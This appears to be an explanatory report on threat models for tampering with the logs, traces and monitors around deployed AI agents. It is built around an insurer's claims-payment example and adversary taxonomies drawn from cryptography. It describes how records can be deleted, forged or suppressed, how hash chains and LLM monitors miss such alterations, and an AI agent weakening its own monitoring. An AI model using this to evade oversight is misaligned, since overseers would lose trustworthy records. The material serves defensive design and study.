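# Threat models for tampering with AI monitoring, logging and data flows

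## The records around a deployed AI system and what tampering means

Companies that deploy AI systems rarely watch them directly. They learn what a system did from records: logs that software writes while the system runs, automated checks on those logs, and alerts that call in a person when a check fails. The monitoring pipeline is the path from an event in the AI system through collection, transport, storage and automated checking to a human reviewer. Anyone who can read the records can learn about the business of the company and its customers. Altering the records can change what the company believes about its AI system, even if the system itself is untouched.

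The pipeline rarely belongs to one company. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops held in 2025 and on 87 papers. Workshop participants complained about logging across distributed infrastructure, and one of the papers warns that "developers, hosts and providers have only partial information" about a system in use.

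### One request and its copies

An AI agent couples a language model with software that can act. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes a loop in which the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the result and repeats until the task is done. The model only produces text, and the code around it, usually called the harness, does the rest. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), the harness assembles a list of messages and sends it to the model. It then parses the reply for a tool call (such as a request to open a file or send an e-mail), runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the longer list back.

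For example, an insurer might use an agent to settle household claims. The insurer is the operator, the organisation that deploys the system for its own purposes. Its harness runs on machines rented from a cloud host. The harness reaches the language model through a router, which forwards requests to one or more model providers (the companies that run the models). It also calls two tool servers: a document server with policies and invoices, and a payments server that moves money. For every run, the harness sends a trace (the ordered record of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and their results) to an observability vendor, an outside company that stores and displays traces. A monitor at the vendor, in this case another language model, reads each trace and alerts a human reviewer at the insurer when something looks wrong.

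A customer reports a burst pipe and claims €8,400. The harness combines her message with the agent's standing instructions and her claim history, and sends everything through the router to the model provider. The reply asks for the claim file. The harness fetches it from the document server, adds it to the message list and sends out the whole list again, so that her papers pass through the router at this step and at every later one. The next reply contains a payment order, which goes to the payments server, and the last reply becomes the letter to the customer. By then there are at least these copies:

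| Place | What it holds about the claim | Which software writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machine | Message list, local log, notes in the agent's memory | Harness |
| Router | Requests to the model and its replies, if the router keeps them | Router |
| Model provider | The same requests and replies, if the provider keeps them | Provider's servers |
| Document server | The claim file and a log of requests for it | Document server |
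| Payments server | Amount, account and time of the payment | Payments server |
| Observability vendor | The trace | Harness, through the vendor's intake |
| Alert | A verdict and perhaps excerpts from the trace | Monitor |

Some real products span more than one of these rows. *Agent System Operations* (2026) compares observability tools and finds that most collect metrics, logs and traces, and that some also do other jobs. For example, Helicone manages a cache of earlier answers, and LangDB tunes routing to control costs.

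The last column of the table matters most in a dispute. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the run's record. A language model read the source code for this audit, and a second vendor's model, given the same code, also found no framework with a record that an outsider could check. The insurer is somewhat better off because the payments server keeps its own records, but the monitor reads the trace, not those records.

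### Reading and altering

Reading a record doesn't change it, so the record itself won't show that someone has read it. Someone who copies the insurer's trace gets the customer's address and bank details, as well as the agent's instructions, which may include the amount above which a person has to approve a payment. Altering a record takes more forms, which are easiest to tell apart using a single payment as an example.

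Suppose the customer complains that her money never came. The payments server did send €8,400, but to an account ending in 31, and hers ends in 13. In fact the document server had returned, at 10:04, a repair invoice bearing the wrong account number. The agent ordered the payment at 10:07. A claims handler approved it at 10:12, too late under the insurer's rule that a person must approve any payment above €5,000 before it leaves. An accurate trace would show all of this. Here is what each kind of tampering does to it:

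- Deletion removes an entry after the harness has written it. Without the 10:04 entry the account number has no source, and the model seems to have made it up.
- Modification changes an entry. If someone rewrites 31 as 13 in the payment order, the trace shows a correct payment and the customer looks mistaken or dishonest.
- Reordering moves the approval ahead of the payment, and the insurer's rule appears to have held. (Where entries carry times, the times have to change too.)
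- Forgery adds an event that never happened, such as a message in which the customer confirms the account ending in 31.
- Delay leaves every entry true and holds it back. An alert that arrives the next morning may come after the bank's last chance to recall the money.
- Suppression before recording keeps the event out of the trace from the start. The payment order never becomes an entry, so nobody needs to delete anything later.

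Cryptography detects some of these kinds of tampering well. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports trials on a log in which every entry has a keyed fingerprint, computed with a secret key from the entry's content and the previous fingerprint. The experimenters changed a field, removed a middle entry, swapped two entries, replaced a fingerprint with random characters, and forged one entry while adjusting the next to match. They made each change 100 times on ten-entry logs, and the check detected all 500 changes. However, the attacker in these trials did not know the key, and the trials did not test withholding an entry or keeping an event from reaching the log.

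Tampering is harder to detect when a harness seals its own record. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent (each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before), then made aider falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it only shows whether anyone changed the record after aider wrote it.

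Suppression can happen without an attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, and its saved record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran the software as released and found that 19 of 28 records in one set of runs were missing calls, for this or one other reason, though each of the 19 appeared complete.

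### What a record needs to settle a dispute

Completeness means that every event that matters has an entry with enough detail to be useful. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. People who sell or buy logs often treat the two as the same. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes them with an invented case in which a firm's agent e-mails documents to outsiders. The agent's log has valid signatures and a hash chain that verifies, but it lists three e-mails, while the mail gateway, which other staff run, shows four. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, states that no party can modify, delete or reorder entries undetected, but lists completeness as a non-goal because it cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

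An entry can also exist but lack the information needed to check a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that the record never includes, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent kept the rule, however many other events the log contains. If the insurer's trace has the word "approved" but leaves out the amount and the account, nobody can tell from it what the handler approved.

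The example of the 10:07 payment and the 10:12 approval depends on the order of the entries. Order is hard to secure when entries come from several machines. According to literature reviewed by Rao and colleagues, communication delays prevent anyone from recording the state of all agents at one instant.

Attribution ties each entry to whoever or whatever caused the event. Nian and colleagues describe this as a chain from user to agent to tool to outside service, and a log that names only the last link doesn't establish who was responsible. Attribution is especially weak for approvals, because the agent's own software often records them. In one of Zhao's e-mails, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the server that issues permissions held no permission for that message. The confirmation establishes only that the window recorded a click. *Separation of Duties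 for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields that compliance guidance calls for, including the agent's identity, the human authoriser, the data that the agent accessed, the operation and a tamper-evident timestamp (one whose later alteration a check can detect). The guidance also calls for software to create each entry when the event happens, because a summary written at the end of the job is a reconstruction.

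Availability means that a record still exists and can be accessed when someone needs it. Zhao includes a case of an e-mail for which that hour's permission log was lost in a storage migration. No surviving record shows permission, but reporting a violation would be an error because the lost log may have contained it. An attacker who cannot falsify a log may therefore still benefit from destroying it.

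The last property, confidentiality, limits the record to readers with a legitimate reason to see it, and it pulls against completeness.

### More detail, more to steal

Investigators want detailed records of what an AI system did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which presents a benchmark for finding the step at which a group of agents went wrong, treats the inputs and outputs of each step as essential to that work. It also warns that these traces can expose private information and proprietary logic, so the benchmark uses traces from controlled tasks instead of real users.

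The insurer's 10:04 entry can explain the wrong account number only if it contains the invoice, or at least the number on it. If every claim is logged this way, the observability vendor holds a second claims archive, possibly with looser access rules than the first. Pirch and colleagues add that intermediate messages may contain sensitive data not intended for the user, so a trace can reveal more than the conversation it documents.

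Some designs reduce the conflict. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the operator disclose them one event at a time. In Zhao's case, the mail gateway logs a fingerprint of each attachment, which is enough to compare what the agent logged with what the gateway delivered. The fingerprint would show a reviewer that two copies of the invoice match, but not whose account was on it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists selective encryption of fields, purpose-limited access and retention limits, but acknowledges that logs which several organisations must piece together need further specification.

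### How agents keep their logs, compared with operating systems

Operating systems faced a version of this problem decades ago, and Pirch and colleagues use them as a benchmark. In their comparison, the language model corresponds to an untrusted user, tools to the system calls through which a program requests files or network access, and the harness to the kernel, the core that grants or refuses those requests. An operating system leaves most logging to ordinary programs, but the kernel provides ways to protect the logs: access rules that users cannot override, append-only files, and strict permissions on log directories.

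Agents mostly lack an equivalent. According to Pirch and colleagues, most write a plain log file in JSON, a common text format, and a malicious tool or skill (an add-on with instructions and sometimes code) can overwrite the file. This is possible because in many of these agents the model, tools, memory and file access all share one zone of trust, so a tool may have the same rights over the log as the code that writes it.

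The researchers tested four open-source agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Each ran in its own virtual machine, which was reset before every test, and a program in the machine's kernel checked for the target event. An attack counted as successful if any of three attempts worked. An attacker who could only send the agent messages was able to tamper with the log file on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw. The attack failed on Nanobot, possibly because the researchers had switched on an optional sandbox for it. A separate attack on security-audit functions succeeded on both agents to which it applied. Changing the language model made little difference to the log attack, which worked on IronClaw with all four models tested and on OpenClaw with three.

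The study covers programs that people install on their own machines, in recommended default settings, and leaves out hosted agents with tighter controls. An insurer's engineers could do better, for instance by letting only the harness write to the log and keeping the log in append-only storage, as Pirch and colleagues recommend. Sending the trace to an outside vendor also keeps a rogue tool on the rented machine from reaching stored entries, but it doesn't protect entries that never leave the machine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has called for logging that resists tampering by the agent systems themselves.

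### A verdict is no better than its trace

Zhao gives a short proof that a monitor that reads only an agent's trace cannot always detect a doctored one, however capable the monitor is. Suppose that in one version of March, the agent made three payments, each with an approval. In a second version, it also made a fourth payment without approval, and the harness left that payment out of the trace. The trace is identical in both versions, so the monitor must return the same verdict for both. "All payments had approval" is false in the second version and "some payment lacked approval" is false in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". The claim that all payments had approval is easier to refute than to confirm, because one authenticated payment and a complete approval log that contains no approval for it are enough to refute it.

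Readers are poor at detecting alterations even when these might leave some clue. Dai and colleagues made one careful change in each of 115 records and showed altered and clean copies, separately, to three language models and a panel of twenty people. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the clean ones. The human panel, by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered copies. A filter had already removed conspicuous changes, so clumsier tampering would presumably be easier to detect. Monitors mostly work out what went wrong in a run from an unaltered record, and the models were much better at this, naming the fault in 74% to 91% of runs.

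It helped to keep a second log outside the harness. In it, the researchers recorded the traffic between harness and model and the processes the harness started, then compared it mechanically with the original record. On 84 runs for which they had fixed every comparison rule in advance, the check reported 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm about tampering on the clean records. The second log can also miss tampering. When the researchers rewrote a failing test result before it reached the model, the false result also entered the log of model traffic, and only the separately logged exit code of the test process exposed it. In the insurer's case, the payments server's records could serve the same purpose as that exit code if someone compared them with the trace.

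### What a threat model contains

These results all hold against some adversaries but not others, so a security claim needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the defender is protecting, who might attack it, what the attackers can do and what the defender assumes is safe. The trust boundary is the line between the parts a design relies on and those it treats as possibly hostile.

Pirch and colleagues protect the agent and its user's data. Their attacker knows the source code and default settings but has no direct access to the machine, and acts through messages or through skills, files and websites the agent uses. They treat the language model as completely untrusted and assume that the initial pairing between user and agent was secure. Dai and colleagues protect the record from the harness, which may omit, invent or alter anything it writes. They assume that the harness cannot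 touch the outside ledger or reach the model by another route, and that the operator is honest. They also tested the assumption about the operator by comparing the ledger with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs. The two matched byte for byte, and an outsider could use such copies to check a dishonest operator's records.

The insurer has to make the same choices. If it fears only the fraudster who planted the invoice, an accurate trace in sealed storage may be enough. If it fears an employee who holds the sealing key, that trace is weak evidence, and the payments server's log is better, provided the employee cannot edit that too. Comparing such adversaries requires knowing where each is positioned, how many points of the pipeline it can see or change, and whether it takes part in the system's normal work.

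## How adversaries are classified by position, reach and participation

Position is the adversary's location: outside, on the network path, on the host, in a supplier or inside the organisation. Reach is how many points of the monitoring pipeline the adversary can see or change, alone or with others. Participation covers whether the adversary takes part in the system's normal operation, and whether it only watches or also acts.

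These distinctions predate AI agents and come from cryptography, network security and research on anonymous communication, which studies how people can exchange messages without an observer learning who is talking to whom. Raymond (2000), in *Traffic Analysis*, classifies attackers as internal or external, passive or active, and static or adaptive, in any combination. *Towards measuring anonymity*, by Díaz, Seys and colleagues, calculates a degree of anonymity from the probability that each user sent a message, as estimated by an attacker who has watched the system. Coakley's slides on that paper, also titled *Towards Measuring Anonymity*, list the attacker's properties as internal or external, passive or active, and local or global.

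Such a measure is useful only to the extent that the attacker it assumes resembles the real one. In *Why I'm not an Entropist*, Syverson complains that anonymity research has applied the wrong metric to the wrong adversary model. The same can happen with logs, for instance when a vendor advertises strong protection against wiretapping to a customer who is mainly worried about the vendor's own staff.

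### Position, and the trouble with "insider"

Raymond's external attacker compromises the wires, while the internal attacker compromises senders, recipients or mixes (servers that collect messages, remove a layer of encryption and send them on in random order). "Internal" therefore means part of the communication system, regardless of who employs the attacker. A company's security department would more likely use "insider" to mean an employee. The router in the insurance example is internal in Raymond's sense, even though the security department would regard it as an outside company.

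One could object that "insider" has no fixed meaning, because it depends on where the designer draws the trust boundary. *Towards an Analysis of Onion Routing Security* (Syverson, Tsudik and colleagues, 2000) describes two configurations of onion routing, which sends a message through several relays that each remove one layer of encryption. The first relay runs either on a remote machine that the user does not trust or on a trusted local machine, such as a company firewall. The software does the same job in both, but the remote relay is a possible enemy, and an attacker who takes it over learns that the user is sending something. The local relay is part of what the design protects, and the analysis assumes that nobody can take it over.

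An engineer at the insurer's observability vendor can also be either an outsider or an insider. The engineer is an outsider if the insurer trusts only its own staff, but an insider if the insurer relies on the vendor to keep traces intact. As an insider, the engineer doesn't need to break in to tamper with the traces.

Requiring a threat model to state its boundary before saying who is inside gives "insider" and "outsider" definite meanings within that model, but it doesn't make two models comparable. Two products may both claim to withstand outsiders while one trusts the cloud host and the other doesn't. A designer can also draw the boundary so widely that everyone dangerous counts as trusted. Naming the adversary's location ("on the rented machine", "at the router") is safer, because the location stays the same when the boundary moves.

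A person's position can also change. A fraudster outside an insurer who steals a claims handler's password gains the handler's access. Which records are still reliable depends on that access, not on whether the fraudster works there.

### The adversary who carries every message

The best-known adversary on a network path comes from Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*. People already knew that public-key encryption worked well against an eavesdropper who only taps the line. Dolev and Yao studied what happens when the adversary is a saboteur who can also impersonate users and alter messages. This saboteur can obtain any message on the network, start conversations as a legitimate user, and receive messages from anyone.

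The saboteur cannot break the encryption, tamper with the directory of public keys or learn another user's private key, but can still defeat a badly designed protocol. Suppose Alice encrypts a message so that only Bob can read it, and Bob confirms receipt by sending the message back, encrypted for the sender named on the envelope. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name on the envelope with his own and forwards it. Bob then encrypts the message for the saboteur, who reads it with his own key.

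Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part repairs the protocol, and Dolev and Yao prove the repaired version secure against anything their saboteur might do. Surprisingly, adding another layer of encryption makes it breakable again. Proving security against so strong an adversary is attractive because the proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as the assumptions about keys hold.

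Internet engineers adopted a similar model. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out an Internet threat model with separate sections on passive and active attacks. In the passage that Arkko (2020) quotes in *Internet Threat Model Evolution*, they give the attacker nearly complete control of the channel and generally presume that the machines at both ends are uncompromised.

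One type of adversary controls a network link between the insurer's rented machine and the observability vendor. If the connection is encrypted and authenticated, this adversary can record, delay or discard the encrypted traffic, so an alert may arrive too late or never. But they can't read the customer's address, or change the account number from 31 to 13 without the receiving software detecting it.

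The Dolev-Yao model fits a compromised log server badly. The server is one of the two endpoints that the Internet threat model assumes are uncompromised, and it holds the private key that Dolev and Yao assume nobody else has. Whoever controls the server can read each entry after it is decrypted and, if the server also signs entries, can sign false ones. Giving the saboteur the server's key would make the model fit, but messages to that server would then no longer be guaranteed secret. An intruder on the server can also go back to entries stored months earlier, whereas a saboteur on the wire gets each message as it passes.

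In another respect, the log server's intruder is weaker than Dolev and Yao's saboteur, because the intruder might not see any traffic between the harness and the payments server. Comparing the trace with the payments log can therefore still work. A design proved secure against one of these adversaries may fail against the other.

Arkko and Farrell (2021), in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, suggest widening the Internet threat model to cover endpoints that are compromised or malicious, or whose interests don't align with users'. An observability vendor would fit the last description, even without a break-in, if it kept its customers' traces longer than they would like in order to improve its own product.

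### Reach: how many points, and which

Anonymity research usually describes an adversary's reach as "local" or "global", but Syverson and colleagues use a finer scale. The smallest case is a single adversary. A multiple adversary controls a fixed, randomly placed set of relays, a roving adversary can move between relays, and a global adversary controls all of them. They state that onion routing gives no protection against the global adversary. They also note that an adversary at one point might observe a link, delay or corrupt its traffic, open connections as a hostile user, or control a relay. Their analysis considers only compromised relays because, they argue, whoever controls a relay can do at least as much as someone observing or disrupting the links next to it.

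Which relays an adversary controls can matter more than how many. To link a sender to a recipient, an adversary needs the first and last relays of a route, and the relays between them add little. If *c* of *r* relays are compromised and the route is chosen at random, the adversary has a *c*/*r* chance of controlling a given end and usually a *c*²/*r*² chance of controlling both. With 5 of 50 relays compromised, the chance of controlling both ends is 1%, but the chance of controlling at least one relay on a five-relay route is about 41%.

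Suppose three companies hold records of the insurer's €8,400 payment: the observability vendor, the company behind the payments server and the model provider. Suppose also that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each one. The attacker can read about the payment by compromising any one of them, but must alter all three records for a false version to survive a comparison.

If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. Suppose two of the companies keep their records in one shared cloud account, so anyone who breaks into it has both sets. The insurer still has three sets of records, but an attacker now has only two things to break into. The chance becomes 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400, which is twenty times as high.

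| How the records are kept | Chance that all three fail | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate accounts | 0.000125 | 0.143 |
| Two companies share an account | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |
| All three share an account | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two columns move in opposite directions. Sharing an account makes it less likely that someone will read about the payment, since there are fewer places to attack, but far more likely that someone will alter the records undetected. An insurer concerned mostly with privacy could reasonably consolidate its records and lose the ability to check them against each other.

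A fairly unlikely common cause can also account for most of the risk. If the three accounts remain separate but there is a 1% chance that someone steals an administrator's password that opens all of them, the chance that all three fail rises to about 0.0101, roughly 81 times the figure for independent failures. A fourth set of records under the same password would lower this only to about 0.0100. A fourth set that the password doesn't open, again with a 5% chance of failing on its own, would lower it to about 0.0005.

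Tor, a public network for anonymous communication, had this problem in practice. Perry (2023) explains in *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol* that the original estimate was that an adversary with a fraction *c*/*n* of the network's entry and exit capacity would identify the users behind (*c*/*n*)² of the traffic. At 10% of capacity, that is 1% of traffic. But flaws in the protocol let a hostile entry relay recognise a hostile exit relay before the user had sent anything. The two could shut down every route they did not jointly control, and the user's software would keep trying until it found one they did. The share then rises to *c*/*n*, or 10%, without the adversary adding any relays. Perry asks analysts to multiply the conditional probabilities of each stage of an attack and to name the dependencies between them. An insurer could look for similar dependencies in its own records by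 asking who administers them, under which passwords, and on whose machines.

### Adversaries who move

An adversary's reach can change during an attack. Raymond's static adversary chooses what to compromise before the protocol starts, whereas an adaptive one can change targets while the protocol runs, for example to follow a message from one mix to the next. The roving adversary of Syverson and colleagues is similar but more limited. It controls at most *c* relays in any one round and can move to others at the end of the round, when the relays it leaves return to normal. Syverson and colleagues justify this recovery by pointing to periodic security checks and system updates.

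Web and e-mail connections are usually too short for a roving adversary to exploit. By the time it has moved, the connection has closed and left no trace on the honest relays. Companies keep logs for months or years, which gives the adversary more time to reach them.

Suppose the 5% in the insurer's case is an annual risk, independent from year to year, and that the insurer needs the records of a payment for three years. Each company then has about a 14.3% chance of being compromised during that time. An intruder can alter each copy while they have access to it, so they don't need access to all three at once. The chance that all three companies are compromised at some point in the three years is about 0.0029, or 23 times the one-year figure. The insurer can reduce this risk by comparing the copies regularly, since the copies would not match if the intruder had altered only one.

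### Participation: watching, cheating and getting caught

Cryptographers describe participation most precisely in work on secure multiparty computation, where several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell start from the two classical kinds of adversary. A semi-honest party, also called "honest-but-curious", follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages it receives. A malicious party may do anything. Dolev and Yao's saboteur is close to the malicious party, but it cannot break the encryption.

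"Passive" is a looser term, and it can hide a difference that matters for monitoring. A wiretapper and an honest-but-curious router both leave the insurer's messages unchanged. The wiretapper has no role in the pipeline, and encrypting the line stops it from reading the customer's papers. The router has to handle each request to forward it, and may see the papers in full if it decrypts the request at its end of the line.

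Aumann and Lindell think that neither of the classical kinds of adversary, semi-honest and malicious, describes most businesses. Assuming that parties are semi-honest is often too trusting, and protecting against malicious parties makes protocols inefficient. They propose the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid the embarrassment and loss of reputation from being caught. A protocol gives security with deterrence factor ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In their basic protocol, one party sends two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to check it, which gives ε = 1/2. Using ten copies raises ε to 9/10. The protocol doesn't prevent cheating, and a party that cheats undetected may learn the others' secrets or bias the result.

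The deterrence factor ε has to be the probability of detection per attempt to cheat, because a party that cheats in one run out of a hundred can be caught in at most 1% of all runs. Aumann and Lindell also require the protocol itself to detect cheating, rather than relying on honest parties to check the messages afterwards. If an insurer could compare its trace with the payments log but never does, the deterrence factor from that comparison is zero.

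Suppose it does compare a random fifth of its payments, nobody at the vendor can predict which ones, and every comparison of an altered entry reveals the mismatch. The chance of detecting a single altered payment is then 20%, and the chance of detecting at least one of five is about 67%. Whether a 20% chance deters someone depends on what they would lose if caught. If a vendor's employee gains €8,400 by hiding one payment, they come out ahead on average as long as getting caught would cost them less than €33,600. If half of all payments are compared, that limit drops to €8,400. The vendor as a company would probably lose far more than either amount if its customers found out, but an employee who is about to leave might not.

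None of this deters a party that only reads. The honest-but-curious router follows the protocol fully, so there is no deviation to detect. The insurer can only limit what the router receives or can decrypt.

### Does participation require intent?

The formal definitions classify a semi-honest party by its behavior, regardless of its intent. Aumann and Lindell write that the semi-honest model mainly represents inadvertent leakage. A vendor whose support tool copies customer traces into a badly protected folder has leaked the same information as a vendor that went looking for it. No attacker caused SWE-agent's missing tool calls, but they had the same effect on the record as deliberate suppression would have had.

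The definition of a covert adversary doesn't depend on motive, although fear of getting caught explains why the definition is useful. It guarantees only that the honest parties will catch an attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, and this guarantee covers every adversary, including one that doesn't care about detection.

There is still a case for asking about intent, because someone who tampers deliberately can choose the worst moment to lose log entries and then hide the loss, which a careless vendor doesn't do. An insurer that checks the same 20 payments every month will probably notice a random fault eventually, but an employee who knows which 20 are checked can avoid them. Intent also affects whether the insurer repairs a setting or calls the police. A threat model can account for this by assuming the worst choice of timing and target, without claiming that anyone intends it. It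 can then also include an AI agent that weakens its own monitoring while pursuing some other task, without first settling what the agent wanted.

### The axes in combination

Seven adversaries from the insurance example show that position, reach and participation vary separately:

| Adversary | Position | Reach | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief who taps the line to the vendor | Network path | One link | Only watches, no part in normal operation |
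| Intelligence service that records all the insurer's traffic | Network path | Every link | Only watches, no part in normal operation |
| Router company that reads what it forwards | Supplier | One point | Takes part, honest-but-curious |
| Cloud host that copies the disks of the harness and the vendor | Host | Two points | Takes part, honest-but-curious |
| Vendor that edits a trace when it expects no comparison | Supplier | One point | Takes part, covert |
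| Claims handler who edits a trace when expecting no comparison | Inside the organisation | One point | Takes part, covert |
| Fraudster who plants an invoice, then breaks into one log after another | Outside at first | Grows during the attack | Fully active |

The thief and the intelligence service differ only in reach, the router company and the vendor only in participation, and the vendor and the claims handler only in position. The insurer therefore can't infer the other two properties from any one of them.

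A few combinations are impossible or rare. A wiretapper with no role in the pipeline can't be honest-but-curious, because the term only applies to a party that has a task to perform honestly. Wide reach is also easier for some parties than for others. Intelligence agencies are a real-world example. *Confidentiality Threat Model* (Barnes, 2015) begins with the documents, released from June 2013, that revealed how these agencies had exploited Internet communications.

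### What a survey of agent security labels

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 and describes each adversary by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The adversary may be external, a semi-trusted principal (such as a malicious user with legitimate but limited access) or in the supply chain. Their knowledge ranges from black-box (seeing only inputs and outputs) through gray-box (knowing the architecture) to white-box (full access). Their goal is to extract private data, alter the agent's behaviour or disrupt its operation. Persistence distinguishes a single interaction from a campaign over many sessions.

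Describing what an adversary knows adds information beyond the number of points they can reach. For example, someone who has only read the insurer's trace may know its approval limit and be better equipped for a later attack.

Chu also classifies attacks by the time between planting and harm. In what the survey calls a cross-session attack, something harmful enters the agent's memory in one session and takes effect in a later one, so no single session contains evidence of both. If the fraudster's invoice led the agent to save a false account number in March and use it in May, a monitor that read each session's trace separately could find nothing wrong with either. To detect the attack, it would have to check the memory across sessions.

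The labels don't cover reach or distinguish watching from acting. They would put a supplier that can alter one record in the same position as one that can alter all of them, and nothing in the list separates the honest-but-curious router from one that rewrites requests. The goal of extracting data comes close to making that distinction, but a thief who breaks in has that goal too. The goals also concern the agent rather than the records about it. Changing 31 to 13 in a stored trace doesn't change the agent's behaviour or operation, so the definitions have no obvious place for it.

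Chu divides an agent system into seven layers. The top layer, governance, depends on the assumption that logs faithfully reflect the agent's intent. The threats listed for it include gaps in accountability and deceptive alignment (roughly, a model that only appears to share its developers' aims), but not a third party who edits the log. Of the survey's 144 assignments of papers to categories, nine are for slow attacks on the top three layers, which include governance. The exact count is uncertain because Chu classified the papers alone and the search left out conference talks and vendor advisories, but reclassifying a few papers would not remove the shortage.

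The survey lists six classes of actor: developer, operator, user, peer agent, supply-chain actor and environment. It connects the operator with logging policy, which fits the insurer well. The router, the cloud host and the observability vendor are harder to place. The survey associates supply-chain actors with tampered models, software packages and tool servers, but a router can read every request without planting anything. Chu's description of the agent's runtime mentions gateways, but the list has no separate entry for the companies that run them.

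## The parties in an AI deployment and what each can see or change

A fuller list than Chu's has ten parties. Eight have already appeared: the customer, the insurer's staff, the cloud host, the model provider, the router, the tool servers, the observability vendor and the agent. The other two are an outside evaluator, which the insurer hires to test the agent, and an authority with a legal right to demand data, such as a court or a police force.

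The table shows the most each party could see or change with its access, whether or not anyone expects it to misuse that access. The last column lists records that others keep, which an investigator could compare with the party's own version.

| Party | Position | Reach | Participation | Independent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Outside | Her own messages and attachments | Takes part, can act | Her bank, the repair firm |
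| Insurer's staff | Inside the organisation | A few claims for a handler, nearly everything for an administrator | Takes part, can act | Payments server, model provider |
| Cloud host | Host | Everything on the rented machine | Takes part, can act | Observability vendor, payments server |
| Outside evaluator | Outside, with access from the insurer | The traces or test runs it receives | Takes part at times, mostly watches | The original traces |
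| Authority | Outside | Every company it can compel | No part in normal operation, mostly watches | The compelled company's file on the request |
| Model provider | Supplier | Every model request and reply | Takes part, can act | Harness, router |
| Router | Supplier | Every model request and reply | Takes part, can act | Model provider's copy compared with the harness's |
| Tool server | Supplier | Calls to that server and their results | Takes part, can act | Harness, the customer's bank |
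| Observability vendor | Supplier | The whole trace and every alert | Takes part, can act | Harness's local log, payments server |
| AI agent | Host | Whatever its credentials open | Takes part, can act | Payments server, model provider |

### Parties familiar from cloud computing

Before it used any AI, an insurer that processed claims on rented servers already had to consider its customers, staff, cloud host, auditors and the courts.

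The customer has the fewest records: her own messages, the papers she attached and the letter she received. She can't alter the trace, but a dishonest customer can put a false invoice into the claim file, and everything the harness later records about that invoice will be accurate. Comparing the invoice with the repair firm's copy would expose the fraud. An honest customer's papers are also useful to the insurer, because her bank statement shows whether the €8,400 arrived and comes from outside the insurer and its suppliers.

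Staff differ widely in their access. A claims handler sees claim files and perhaps alerts. An administrator may hold the passwords for both the rented machine and the vendor's dashboard, and could edit the local log, stop the harness from sending traces, or raise the monitor's alert threshold. The payments server and the model provider would still have records of requests from the hours in which the trace is empty, so comparing the number of entries on both sides could reveal the gap.

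The cloud host controls the software underneath the rented machine. It can copy the disk and the working memory, including the plaintext message list and the passwords the harness uses, stop the machine, or hold back its traffic. Special hardware can keep the host out of part of the memory, but the insurer in the example doesn't use it. Copying leaves no mark in anyone else's records. Altering log entries is riskier, because the observability vendor already has its own copy of those the harness has sent.

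An outside evaluator reads the traces or test runs that the insurer supplies. It could omit a finding from its report, but a bigger weakness is that even an honest evaluator sees only a sample. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a malicious router can behave normally except when a request contains a certain tool name or keyword. An auditor who sends a limited number of test requests therefore sees only good behaviour. Even if the router altered payments at random, say one in 10,000, a batch of 200 test claims would have only about a 2% chance of including an altered one.

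An authority with a legal right to data can order a company to hand over what that company can read, so what the authority can see depends on which companies it can compel and what they have kept. If the router company keeps no requests, an order for last month's requests produces nothing. The authority normally only reads data, though a preservation order can stop a scheduled deletion. A secrecy order can prevent the company from telling the insurer, in which case the only record of the access may be the company's own file on the request.

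### The model provider and the hosted agent

FINOS's *Tampering with the foundational model*, an entry in a risk catalogue for financial firms, classes a hosted model provider as a third-party supplier, with the usual supply-chain, insider and software-integrity threats. This is correct, but it leaves out that a model provider ordinarily needs to process the customer's text unencrypted, whereas a storage company can store files that the customer has encrypted. A firewall doesn't prevent this exposure, because it has to let requests through to the model. Podala Narasimha's *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) lists the exposure among the risks that remain after every other control, since sensitive text in a request reaches the provider by design, and only contracts and rules on where data may go apply after that.

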